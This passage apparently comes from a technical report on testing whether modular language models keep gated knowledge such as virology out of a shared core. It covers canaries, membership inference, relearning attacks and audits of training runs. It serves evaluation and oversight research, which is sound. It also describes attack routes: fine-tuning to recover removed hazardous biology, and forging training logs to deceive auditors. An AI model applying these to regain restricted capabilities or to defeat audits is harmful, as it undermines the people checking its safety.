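The same score is much stronger evidence against a small ε for the whole domain. A filtered model has no information about the coin flips, so its chance of getting at least 600 right is about 1.4 in 10 billion. With δ = 0, bounded influence allows the core at most e^ε times that chance. ε must therefore be at least 19.7 for the core to have a 5 per cent chance of such a score. This follows directly from the formula for bounded influence, without the theorem about single records.

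Steinke and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD, using 5,000 canaries. They obtained lower limits of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 where the proven upper limits were 1, 2, 4 and 8. The auditor could see the parameters after every step and insert artificial gradients. When the auditor could insert only ordinary images and see only the final model, the estimates became much weaker as the amount of other training data grew. This suggests the estimates would be weak for a language model, whose canaries would be a tiny part of billions of tokens.

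A low estimate therefore doesn't imply a low ε. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the method generally doesn't give the tightest bound, even for simple Gaussian noise. In an idealised example of this kind, Steinke and colleagues got a lower bound of 2.675 when the true ε was 4.38.

The developer of a modular model can use the more sensitive approach, because they can see every training step. At a given step, they compute the gradient from training the core on each version of a canary. They then measure how far the core's actual change points in the direction that would make that version more likely. They add up the results over many steps and guess the version with the higher total. Doing this for 1,000 canaries at every step would take a lot of computation, so the developer may have to use a sample of steps.

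### What canaries miss

Passing a canary test is weak evidence of isolation, because canaries mainly detect memorised strings. A core can learn how virologists reason, or which laboratory techniques are used together, without memorising any particular sentence.

Gradient routing may make this problem worse. Ghosal and colleagues argue that shared neurons tend to lose facts that appear in only one document. If they are right, GRAM's core could learn a lot of general virology and still score about 500 on canaries that each appeared once.

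Canaries should also resemble the text they stand in for, because some kinds are harder to remove than others. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 planted ones, split equally among random characters, invented personal details and false or adversarial answers. They then tried to remove each group by further training, and used a strong attack to tell whether a model had been trained on it. With one removal method, the random characters became hard to detect after two passes and then easy again. For the other two groups, the attack stayed at least 80 per cent accurate throughout. A developer who tested only the random characters and stopped after two passes could have wrongly concluded that the method had removed all three groups.

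A developer could test for more general learning by planting patterns. They might invent a family of viruses that follows 20 rules, such as whether the larger members infect plants or animals, and choose each rule by a coin flip. Several hundred gated documents would illustrate each rule without stating it, and the developer would then ask the core about new members of the family. An isolated core would get 15 or more rules right only 2 per cent of the time. A core that had learned enough to get each rule right 80 per cent of the time would reach that score in about 80 per cent of cases. A test with only 20 rules would miss a small leak, but it could detect learning that tests of isolated facts can't.

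### Membership inference

A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a particular text was in its training data, so it can test real virology papers as well as planted sentences. The simplest version classifies any passage with a low loss as training data. This is unreliable, because some passages are easy for every model to predict.

Stronger attacks use reference models to account for this. In LiRA (the likelihood ratio attack), the attacker trains many models with a given passage and many without it, then fits a normal distribution to the losses on that passage in each group. Suppose cores have an average loss of 3.00 on a passage when it was in their gated data and 3.03 when it was not, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in both groups. A loss of 2.99 from the core under test is then exp(2 − 0.125), or about 6.5, times as likely if the passage was in its gated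 data as if it was not. With perfect isolation the two distributions would be identical, so the ratio would always be 1.

Hayes and colleagues showed in 2024 that weaker attacks can make unlearning look more effective than it is. They trained 256 image classifiers and made each forget 40 different sets of images, which produced 10,240 models. Before any unlearning, both a standard attack, which applied one rule to every image, and a version of LiRA adapted to each image were more than 78 per cent accurate. After the two best unlearning methods, the standard attack fell below 55 per cent, close to guessing. The adapted attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the standard attack.

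Averages also hid large differences between images. Every unlearning method made some of the forgotten images easier to identify, and two leading methods made more than half of the images that were supposed to stay in the training data easier to identify. Unlearning can also raise a model's loss on a passage so far above normal that it reveals the attempt to remove it. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) therefore distinguishes whether an attacker can tell that a record existed from whether the model has really lost it.

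Even strong membership inference attacks are weak against language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to run the LiRA attack at a realistic scale. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random training passage higher than a random passage from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

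With a single pass through a suitably sized dataset, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size and was only 0.553 at 1 billion parameters. Repetition made the attack more successful. For a 44-million-parameter model, two passes through half the data raised AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Passages the model saw later in training also tended to be easier to identify. Because GRAM's training oversampled virology, its gated text might be easier to detect than text seen only once.

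Attacks that need less compute do even worse. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested several on Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none had an AUC significantly above 0.5. These models had trained on the text in the ordinary way, with no parameters shielded from it. If an attack can't detect ordinary training, its failure against a core is very weak evidence that the core is isolated.

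Membership inference may be easier on fine-tuned models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports strong results from comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it started from, mainly on tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. A developer could compare a served core with a filtered model in the same way, though the signal from pretraining is probably much weaker.

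A weak attack can still refute the claim of no influence if the developer combines its results over many passages. Suppose the developer flips a coin for each of 2,000 virology passages to decide whether it goes into the gated data or stays out of training entirely, which puts about 1,000 in each group. If the core is isolated, the attack's AUC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.013. An AUC of 0.553 would be four standard deviations above chance, even though the attack would often be wrong about individual passages.

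The random split is essential. Some earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8 by comparing text from before a model's training cutoff with newer text, but Hayes and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that such an attack may only be detecting differences between old and new text. Similarly, comparing gated virology papers with ones published after training could make a perfectly isolated core appear to leak.

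*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that the attack is more useful for ranking records by risk than for identifying which ones a model was trained on. If a core fails the test, the ranking can help decide which gated passages to examine first.

A test can show that a passage influenced a model even if nobody can practically extract the passage. In the 2025 experiments, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 passages that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in a 140-million-parameter model's training data, and 713 of them were. They then estimated how many attempts an attacker would need to make the model reproduce the second 50 tokens of each passage from the first 50. Even the easiest of the 713 would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

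## Tests that can show the knowledge is still usable

Canaries and membership inference can show that gated text influenced a core, but testing whether the knowledge is usable requires trying to elicit the capability. Developers of modular models have mostly measured the core's loss on restricted text, then fine-tuned the core to see how easily it improves.

### Why a high loss is weak evidence

Deleting a module can raise the loss on virology text without removing the model's knowledge of virology. A language model computes a score for each possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the complete model gives "capsid" a probability of 0.5 where it is the correct next token, and deleting the module lowers the logit for "capsid" by 5 in every context. The probability falls to 0.0067, and the loss on that token rises from 0.69 to 5.01. The core now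 appears to lack the knowledge, but anyone can restore the original prediction by adding 5 to that logit.

GRAM's core may be prone to such distortion on exactly the text that matters, because it never practises predicting labelled virology without the module.

*Beyond Data Filtering* deals with this by calibrating the losses. After deleting SGTM's reserved parameters, the researchers add one trainable number to the logit of each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. They choose these numbers to minimise

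loss on gated text + 100 · loss on retained text

The weight of 100 stops the calibration from improving predictions of gated text while worsening predictions of other text. The researchers calibrated the filtered models in the same way, so the comparison is fair. SGTM's higher loss on biology articles was measured after calibration. The researchers estimated the leakage of about 0.7 per cent without calibration, to simplify comparisons between model sizes, so distorted outputs may have made the leakage look smaller than it was.

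Calibration can only correct an error that is the same in every context. If deletion makes "capsid" too unlikely in virology papers and too likely elsewhere, adjusting by a single number can't correct both errors.

An average can also mislead because a few tokens can raise it. If the loss rose by 25 on 2 per cent of tokens, the average would rise by 0.5 even if the core predicted the rest as well as before. The SGTM researchers therefore plotted the calibrated loss of individual tokens in the biology test set. Losses had risen moderately across many tokens, with no long tail of extreme values, so the failure is probably not confined to a few words. But the core could still have the knowledge and no longer use it, which could also raise the loss moderately on many tokens.

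### Relearning tests

In a relearning test, the tester fine-tunes a copy of the core on some restricted text and measures how much the copy improves. If the knowledge is still in the weights but no longer affects the output, a little fine-tuning should make it usable again.

Fast improvement during fine-tuning doesn't by itself prove that the core still holds gated knowledge, because fine-tuning also teaches it new things. Rosati and colleagues' artificial model recovered its task in one step even though it did not depend on the excluded data. The tester therefore needs to fine-tune a filtered model on the same text for the same number of steps. If the core then performs better than the filtered model, it had probably already learned something from the gated text.

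Roland and colleagues ran this comparison on the children's stories. They fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 sequences from each removed topic, or about 33,000 tokens per topic. The table gives the compute ratio on the removed topics.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered models | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Frozen core with adapters | 0.69 | 0.77 |
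| Unlearning after training (MaxEnt) | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about restricted text. Fine-tuning brought its score almost back to the baseline's score of 1. GRAM's score rose by 0.09, but so did the scores of the filtered models, which had never seen the removed topics, so the rise does not by itself show that hidden knowledge came back.

The score after fine-tuning is more informative than the size of the rise. When Roland and colleagues set p_as to 1, so that the core learned from every gated batch, fine-tuning raised the core's ratio only from 0.89 to 0.97. This core had learned far more about the removed topics than the filtered models had, but its ratio rose slightly less because it had less room to improve.

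The SGTM researchers measured how much text it took to fully restore the knowledge. They fine-tuned all of each model's parameters on an equal mixture of biology and other Wikipedia text, and counted the biology tokens needed to match the loss of an ordinary model trained on all the data.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
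| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The training corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The attacker needed about two-thirds of that amount to overcome SGTM and the strict filter, but less than a tenth of it to overcome RMU.

But SGTM's core was also slightly worse on general text, and a weaker model may learn more slowly. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, chosen to match SGTM's loss on general knowledge. SGTM then took about as long as the weakly filtered model, so general weakness doesn't seem to explain its resistance.

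In the same check, SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, before the two curves converged. The researchers suggest that SGTM may have removed some of the biology only superficially. The early drop would help an attacker with a small budget, but the number of tokens needed for full recovery doesn't reflect it, so testers should report the whole loss curve.

### Telling recovery from new learning

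In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) use a test that distinguishes recovering old knowledge from learning it anew. They split the facts that a model is supposed to have forgotten into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help in guessing the other. They then fine-tune the model on the first group and test it on the second.

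Suppose a model has unlearned the birthdays of 100 unrelated people. The tester fine-tunes it on 80 of them and asks about the other 20. The 80 birthdays reveal nothing about the other 20, so if the model starts answering correctly, those 20 must still have been in its weights. With this approach, Deeb and Roger recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy that models had before unlearning.

The method works best for facts that are independent of each other, and much of virology is interconnected. Ghosal and colleagues faced a similar problem with the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned their model on one part of the text, with the books' sinks switched off, and measured the loss on another part. The same characters and places appear throughout the series, so any model would learn something about the second part from the first. Their conclusion therefore depends on comparing their model with one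 retrained without the books, which improved at nearly the same rate. A model that had unlearned the books after training lost the effect of unlearning within 10 steps.

Roland and colleagues don't report a test on independent facts, but a developer could build one from gated papers that report unrelated measurements. A filtered model would still be worth including. If its score on the held-out facts also rises, either the facts are not independent or the questions reveal something about the answers.

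In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers had a language model rewrite biology papers to contain false information, hoping that training on them would make filtered models harder to retrain. Instead, the training often raised the models' scores on questions about hazardous biology. False papers shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the models had become familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions. If a relearning test used only these questions, this effect could easily look like recovered knowledge.

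### How much fine-tuning is enough

*Deep Ignorance* tested its filtered models with much more fine-tuning than the modular pretraining studies used. The researchers fine-tuned the models for two passes over a collection of biology papers, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran this attack four times, twice updating every parameter and twice training low-rank adapters. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazardous-knowledge scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking.

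To test GRAM's dual-use models, Roland and colleagues trained them on 512 sequences, or about half a million tokens, from each removed domain. They allowed up to 200 passes over this text and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, a reasonable way to get the most out of a small sample. But *Deep Ignorance* gave its attacker nearly 300 times as much distinct text. Roland and colleagues say their budget represents a limited attacker, and that someone with much more data or computing power should expect to recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

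Roland and colleagues also used the same fine-tuning budget, half a million tokens, for every model size, which makes their scaling result hard to interpret. The effect of fine-tuning shrank as the models grew, but so did the budget as a share of each gated domain's training data. At 50 million parameters, each domain had about 2.4 million training tokens, so the budget was 22 per cent of the domain. At 5 billion parameters, each domain had about 250 million tokens, so it was only 0.2 per cent. Roland and colleagues recognise that this would be expected to reduce the effect. Giving the attacker the same share at the largest size would have taken about 54 million tokens per domain. The trend therefore doesn't show that larger cores resist an attacker whose resources grow with the model.

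A real attacker's budget is hard to estimate. *Deep Ignorance* points out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand, and suggests that good data may be harder to obtain than compute. As evidence, it says the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. The argument seems plausible for specialised information that few people have written down. It is less reassuring for published science, since GRAM's virology corpus came from an online repository of papers.

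Whatever the budget, a core that passes shows only that these methods did not recover the capability within that budget. A different attack might still succeed. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that its own results, like those of similar tests, can only give a lower bound on how badly a model could behave in the worst case. But a successful attack within the stated budget refutes the claim that nobody can recover the capability with those resources.

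Attackers can also try to extract knowledge through prompts alone, which matters most when the developer keeps the weights private. A short prompt can teach a model much less than fine-tuning can, so a successful prompt is usually better evidence that the knowledge was already there, unless the prompt contains the answer in some form. Ghosal and colleagues allow for this by comparing the length of the text the model reproduces with the length of the prompt needed to elicit it. With the Harry Potter sinks off, their model gave similar results to the retrained one. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering did better than circuit breaking against one type of prompt attack and worse against another, so testers need to try several types.

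### A claim that a test can refute

No finite set of tests can cover every possible attack, but a developer can make a narrower claim that other people could refute. It needs a budget, a filtered reference, a margin and a number of training seeds:

*We trained n cores and n filtered models from different random seeds. After the strongest of the listed attacks, using at most B tokens of restricted text and T steps, the cores' average score is less than m above the filtered models' average.*

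To allow for chance differences between runs, let x_C and x_F be the average scores of the cores and the filtered models, and s_C and s_F their standard deviations between runs. The claim passes when

x_C − x_F + t · √(s_C²/n + s_F²/n) < m

Here t is a constant from standard statistical tables that adjusts for the small number of runs. The left-hand side is an upper limit on the true difference, usually with 95 per cent confidence. The developer should choose m before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to pick a value that the core happens to satisfy.

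GRAM does well by this standard on the children's stories. Roland and colleagues trained each method with three seeds. After fine-tuning, the average scores were 0.855 for GRAM and 0.870 for filtering, with 90 per cent intervals of ±0.024 and ±0.012. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the upper limit on GRAM's excess over filtering is about 0.01, so GRAM would pass with a margin of 0.02. However, this result only covers an attacker with 33,000 tokens, and GRAM's core was slightly weaker than the filtered models on general text. Roland and colleagues don't report a control like the one for SGTM, with filtered checkpoints of matching general ability.

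Three seeds might be too few for a tight margin elsewhere. The intervals for GRAM imply a standard deviation of about 0.014 between runs. The table shows the upper limit if both methods vary this much and their averages are exactly equal.

| Training runs per method | Upper limit on the difference |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.011 |

GRAM's results at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters come from only one run per method, so they give no estimate of the variation between runs. If the variation were the same as on the stories, a single pair of models with equal scores could support a margin of about 0.03, but there is little reason to assume that a 5-billion-parameter model trained on web text varies as much as a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The results for the largest models are encouraging, but they can't establish a match within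 a stated margin. Repeating the attack on the same core wouldn't solve this, because it would show only how much the attack varies.

The margin should also relate to practical consequences, because a difference of 0.02 in compute ratio is hard to translate into help with a laboratory procedure. Filtered models keep some ability, so a developer who wants to call a core safe also needs an absolute limit on what it can do after the attack.

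### Practical tasks and instruction tuning

GRAM's evidence consists almost entirely of loss measurements. The main exception is a set of sample stories. Given an opening about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his home, GRAM wrote about a small alien when the alien module was on and about tiny robots when it was off. These samples illustrate the effect, but one continuation from each configuration is too few to test it.

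Roland and colleagues note that loss strongly predicts performance on practical tasks but may not give a complete picture. The SGTM study also relies on losses, because its models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. The multiple-choice questions in *Deep Ignorance* come closer to testing practical use, but answering them is still far from helping someone plan an experiment.

None of these three studies tested its models after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, although nearly every commercial chatbot goes through it.

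Jin and colleagues give a reason to take this gap seriously. They tuned several models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, with the life-science examples removed. The table gives accuracy on the biology part of WMDP before and after tuning. For the middle column, they deleted the REX model's new experts before tuning. For the last column, they reattached the experts during tuning and deleted them afterwards.

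| Model | RMU | REX, tuned without the experts | REX, tuned with the experts attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 44.1% → 78.3% | 32.4% → 63.0% | 32.4% → 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.6% → 64.6% | 29.6% → 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 29.2% → 60.8% | 33.6% → 55.7% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

The tuning data contained little or no biology, so most of the improvement probably came from recovering removed knowledge. Getting better at answering questions in general doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because the same tuning changed the original models' scores by only about a point. Someone adapting the model for office work could therefore undo much of the removal unintentionally.

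Jin and colleagues emphasise the last column, where REX did much better than its rivals. They explain that text related to biology mostly updates the attached experts, so deleting the experts also removes what the model relearned. But only the developer has those experts. Anyone who downloads the public model has to tune it without them, so the middle column is probably a better guide to what would happen in that case. Each figure comes from a single seed, and there is no filtered model for comparison.

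These models had already learned the restricted biology during pretraining, so they had more to recover than GRAM's core would, and much more than a frozen core trained on well-filtered text. A developer could measure the difference by giving a core and a filtered model the same instruction tuning, with no examples from the gated domains, and testing both before and after.

Tuning with the removable parts attached, as Jin and colleagues do, might also help GRAM, but it would invalidate the no-influence proof for a frozen core.

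## What an outside checker can verify

Most of the tests so far need access that only the developer has. A regulator or customer usually starts after training and has a copy of the core, a training log that the developer wrote, or only the ability to send the model questions. Even limited access can refute a claim of no influence, for example if the core gets far more canaries right than guessing would explain. Confirming the claim is harder, because training with or without the gated text might have produced the same core.

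### The same weights from different data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how a developer could exploit this. A gradient step uses the average gradient over a batch of examples, and two different batches can have the same average.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0 and serves as its prediction, and the loss is half the squared error. On a batch of 1 and 5, the average gradient is θ − 3, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to 0.3. A batch of 2 and 4 also moves θ to 0.3. If someone asks the developer to delete the 5, the developer can leave the model unchanged, replace the first batch with the second in the training log, and present the log as evidence of retraining. Anyone who recomputes the step will get the logged result. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

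Large batches make it easier to find a close match, because their average gradients vary less. Let σ² be the variance of a single example's gradient, summed over all parameters. The average over b examples has a probability of at most σ²/(b · r²) of being a distance r or more from the overall mean. With σ² = 1 and r = 0.1, that bound is 10 per cent for a batch of 1,000 and 1 per cent for a batch of 10,000. If two batch averages are both within r of the mean, they are within 2r of each other.

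Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. To forge a step, they drew many random batches from the examples they were allowed to keep and chose the one whose result came closest to the logged parameters. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining distance was about 10⁻⁶.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that the only auditable claim a developer can make about unlearning is to have run a particular algorithm. The definitions of no influence and certified unlearning support this conclusion, since both concern the distribution of models that a procedure produces, not any single model. More thorough testing of the finished model can't replace evidence about the procedure, because under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient test can find every behaviour that a developer has deliberately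 hidden.

### How hard forging is in practice

In a real network, a forged batch has to produce the right change in all of the millions of parameters, whereas in the toy example it only has to match one average. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta et al., 2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same step. A checker can test these conditions efficiently at a given checkpoint, and they held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled, including some that the earlier method would have classed as forgeable.

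The disagreement is mostly about rounding. Thudi and colleagues let the checker accept a small error, because different hardware can give slightly different results. Baluta and colleagues require an exact match. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured how much error a checker would need to allow an honest developer in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024).

For a digit-recognising network, repeating a genuine training step on the same type of graphics processor gave errors of about 10⁻⁸, so a forgery with an error of 10⁻⁶ would be detectable. Deterministic settings reduced the error from repeating a genuine step to zero, but between two types of processor it could still reach 10⁻⁶. A checker who sets the limit at 10⁻⁸ might reject an honest developer who used a different type of processor, while a looser limit makes forgery easier.

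Forgery is also easier when the forger has to replace less of the batch. When Suliman and colleagues replaced every example, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest ones in two of the three number formats they tested, and about 100 times as large in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language model training. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was much easier, and in bfloat16 the error was sometimes about the same size as an honest one.

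These experiments suggest that a developer who secretly trained the core on whole batches of virology would struggle to pass them off as general text. A single virology passage among hundreds of general ones would be easier to hide. But the largest network tested had 5.7 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

Better forgeries may also be possible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves for several kinds of model that only a small share of possible data points would give nearly the same update as a given point. But the proof covers only one step at a time, and leaves open whether a forger could let the parameters drift and repair them later. *zkUnlearner* (2025) points out that the replacement batch need not be the same size as the original.

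### Evidence about the training run

Even if forging proves impractical, a checker needs a log to compare with the weights. The way to check a log that takes the least computing is to repeat parts of the training. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records the data used between them, and the checker reruns a few of these segments. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* that this approach, called proof-of-learning, gives up rigorous security guarantees to work for large networks. Suppose a run has 100 segments and the checker reruns 10 at random. The checker is almost certain to find at least one falsified segment if the developer falsified 50, but has only a 42 per cent chance if the developer falsified five.

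Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, add a test that is cheap enough to apply to every segment. It uses the fact that a model briefly predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, they compute

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

If the developer really trained on passage d in a given segment, M should jump at the next checkpoint. The checker needs to test only about 1 per cent of the passages.

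Taking away the developer's choice of data order also makes forging harder. The developer computes a cryptographic hash of the dataset, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character, and uses the hash to generate the starting parameters and the order of the data. Swapping one document therefore changes every batch in the run.

This method can miss secret additions, because the checker can't test passages they don't know about. Extra training text tends to move the parameters further than expected, and adding 5 per cent computer code to one segment of ordinary web text made a visible difference. But GRAM's virology corpus was only 0.25 per cent the size of its general text, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can miss modest additions to a few segments. The test is therefore better at confirming that a model was trained on the declared text than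 at ruling out undeclared virology.

Repeating the whole run would catch such additions if the results matched exactly. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got exact matches across three types of graphics processor. In their method, the developer and the auditor both calculate with extra precision and then round. If one processor gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers would give 2 and 3, so the developer records which way it rounded such borderline values and the auditor rounds them the same way. If the two runs still disagree, a binary search over the checkpoints' hashes finds the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints.

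The rounding records for GPT-2 took up about 18 megabytes for a step on 512 tokens. At the same rate per token, the records for GRAM's 16 billion tokens would take up about 560 terabytes, and probably more given its 800-million-parameter model. Srivastava and colleagues also leave training across many processors to future work, although developers train all large models that way.

Trusted hardware lets a checker verify a training run without repeating the computation. Some chips have a protected mode in which they sign a statement about which program they ran and on what data. Srivastava and colleagues mention two drawbacks: training runs more slowly, and an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one chip can defeat the whole scheme. Key extraction is a particular worry here because the developer under inspection may well own the chips.

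A zero-knowledge proof requires no trust in the hardware and reveals neither the data nor the weights. The developer first commits to the data and weights, for example by publishing a hash, then proves mathematically that a calculation on the committed values gave a certain result. Sun, Bai and colleagues developed such proofs for neural network training in *zkDL* (2023). According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), these proofs take tens of seconds for a network with 10 million parameters. The survey also describes Kaizen, a system that combines the proofs for individual training steps into a compact proof for a long run.

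Proving each training step is far too slow for language models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per step on an image network, while Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes. The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues tested had 18,000 steps. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take about six months, even if every step were as small as the image network's.

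Liang and colleagues get much better speeds by proving a finished model's loss on a given text instead. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses the text, and the developer proves the loss. An auditor could use this to check for a measured match between a core and a filtered model, by choosing virology passages and comparing the two models' proved losses. But the proof doesn't cover how the developer trained the model, so the auditor would still need evidence that the "filtered" model had trained on filtered data.

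| Method | What it can establish | Reported cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests (Choi and colleagues) | The model trained on most of the declared text | 1.3% of training compute, plus any reruns | 124 million parameters trained; checkpoints of up to 1 billion tested |
| Full repetition (Srivastava and colleagues) | The run followed the declared procedure | 1.2–1.4 times normal training time for the developer, 1.3–1.7 for the auditor | 117 million (fine-tuning only) |
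| Trusted hardware | A known program ran on known data, if the signing keys are safe | Some loss of speed | Not tested by Srivastava and colleagues |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (Kaizen) | Every step followed the declared rule | 15–22 minutes per step | About 10 million |
| Zero-knowledge proof of loss (Liang and colleagues) | The finished model has a certain loss on chosen text | 131 seconds at the largest size, for the main operations only | 13 billion |

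### Checking a modular model

A frozen core is easier to check than most models, because the checker needs neither the gated text nor the modules. The checker can rerun the core's training with the general text, the developer's code and the same random seed. If the core was isolated, then with deterministic settings and the same hardware, the rerun should produce a core identical to the released one, as in the paired-run test. This holds even if the original run alternated general and gated batches. The paired-run test shows only that the code can isolate a core, while a matching rerun rules out side channels, such as a shared optimizer, in the run that produced the released core.

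Rerunning GRAM as published would be less useful, because the checker would also need the gated text and the modules, and a match would not show that the core was isolated.

A successful rerun doesn't show that the developer labelled the text correctly. A checker could read a random sample of the general text, but a sample can easily miss rare material. If n random sequences contain no virology, the checker can be 95 per cent confident only that virology makes up less than about 3/n of the text. For 3,000 sequences the limit is 0.1 per cent, which in GRAM's case still allows 16 million tokens. Lowering the limit to half a million tokens, the amount Roland and colleagues gave their attacker, would take about 96,000 sequences with no virology. The checker could use a classifier to find the most suspicious documents, but it might miss the same kinds of text as the developer's classifier.

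The developer can also let gated text influence which general text goes into the run. For example, they could train another model on virology and have it write some of the "general" documents. The rerun would still match perfectly. Thudi and colleagues recognise that even when a proof shows exactly which data went into a calculation, the checker also needs to know where the data came from. One solution is to require that the general text come from a public archive that existed before the project began, and that a fixed rule select the documents.

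Data owners sometimes have simpler evidence. If a hospital withholds its records until the developer has published a hash of the finished core, the records cannot have influenced that core. FlexOlmo's design allows this because the public model is trained first. The method doesn't work for published virology papers, which the developer could have had before training the core.

Checkers need the same kind of evidence for any training after pretraining. That evidence may be harder to get, because the method that Choi and colleagues use to fix the data order doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the training data in advance.

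### Deleting a module or switching it off

After verifying a core, a checker still has to confirm that users receive it. If the developer releases the weights without the module, anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the verified core's hash. If the hashes match, the guarantee no longer depends on how the developer or the users behave. Counting the parameters isn't enough, because a developer can merge a low-rank adapter into the core's matrices without changing their size.

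Deleting the module from the public file doesn't delete the developer's own copies. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) suggest that data protection law may require real removal, while suppressing a model's outputs may be enough for harmful knowledge. A patient who wants their records erased would want every copy of the module gone, but the developer has to keep a copy of a virology module for the vetted laboratories.

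If the developer only switches the module off for certain users, the proof about the core still holds, but it doesn't establish what those users can access. The module remains on the server, and anyone who steals the complete weights can switch it on. The guarantee also depends on the software that checks users' identities and permissions. Wutschitz and colleagues assume that every user has to log in and that changes to permissions take effect immediately. Someone who steals a virologist's password could therefore use the virology module without violating the paper's definition of non-interference. A server that checks permissions only at login would leave the module on for a user who lost access after logging in.

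Wutschitz and colleagues' rule is that a group may use only data that every member is allowed to see, so the module has to be switched off when someone without access joins a shared conversation. Any earlier answers that drew on the module should also stay hidden from the new member. Caching can also cause a leak. To save time, many systems store the model's intermediate results for text that occurs in several requests. If the system computes these results with the module on and reuses them for a member of the public, the module affects that person's answer even though it is switched off.

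A customer with a copy of the verified core can send the server some prompts and check that the token probabilities match. This check covers only those prompts, and a dishonest developer might recognise the customer and treat them differently. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a committed model produced a particular answer. They are probably too slow to use for every message, but an auditor could demand them for a random sample of past answers. If the module had wrongly affected 1 per cent of answers, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

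*ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's responses to an authorised training dataset without revealing the dataset or the weights. To rule out training on virology data, the link would also have to show that the model was trained on nothing else.

The simplest precaution is to run the public service on separate servers that never hold the module. Then a bug or a stolen password on those servers can't switch the module on, and an auditor can check the files there against the hash of the verified core. The developer has to run other machines for vetted users, which gives up some of the convenience of a single model with switches.
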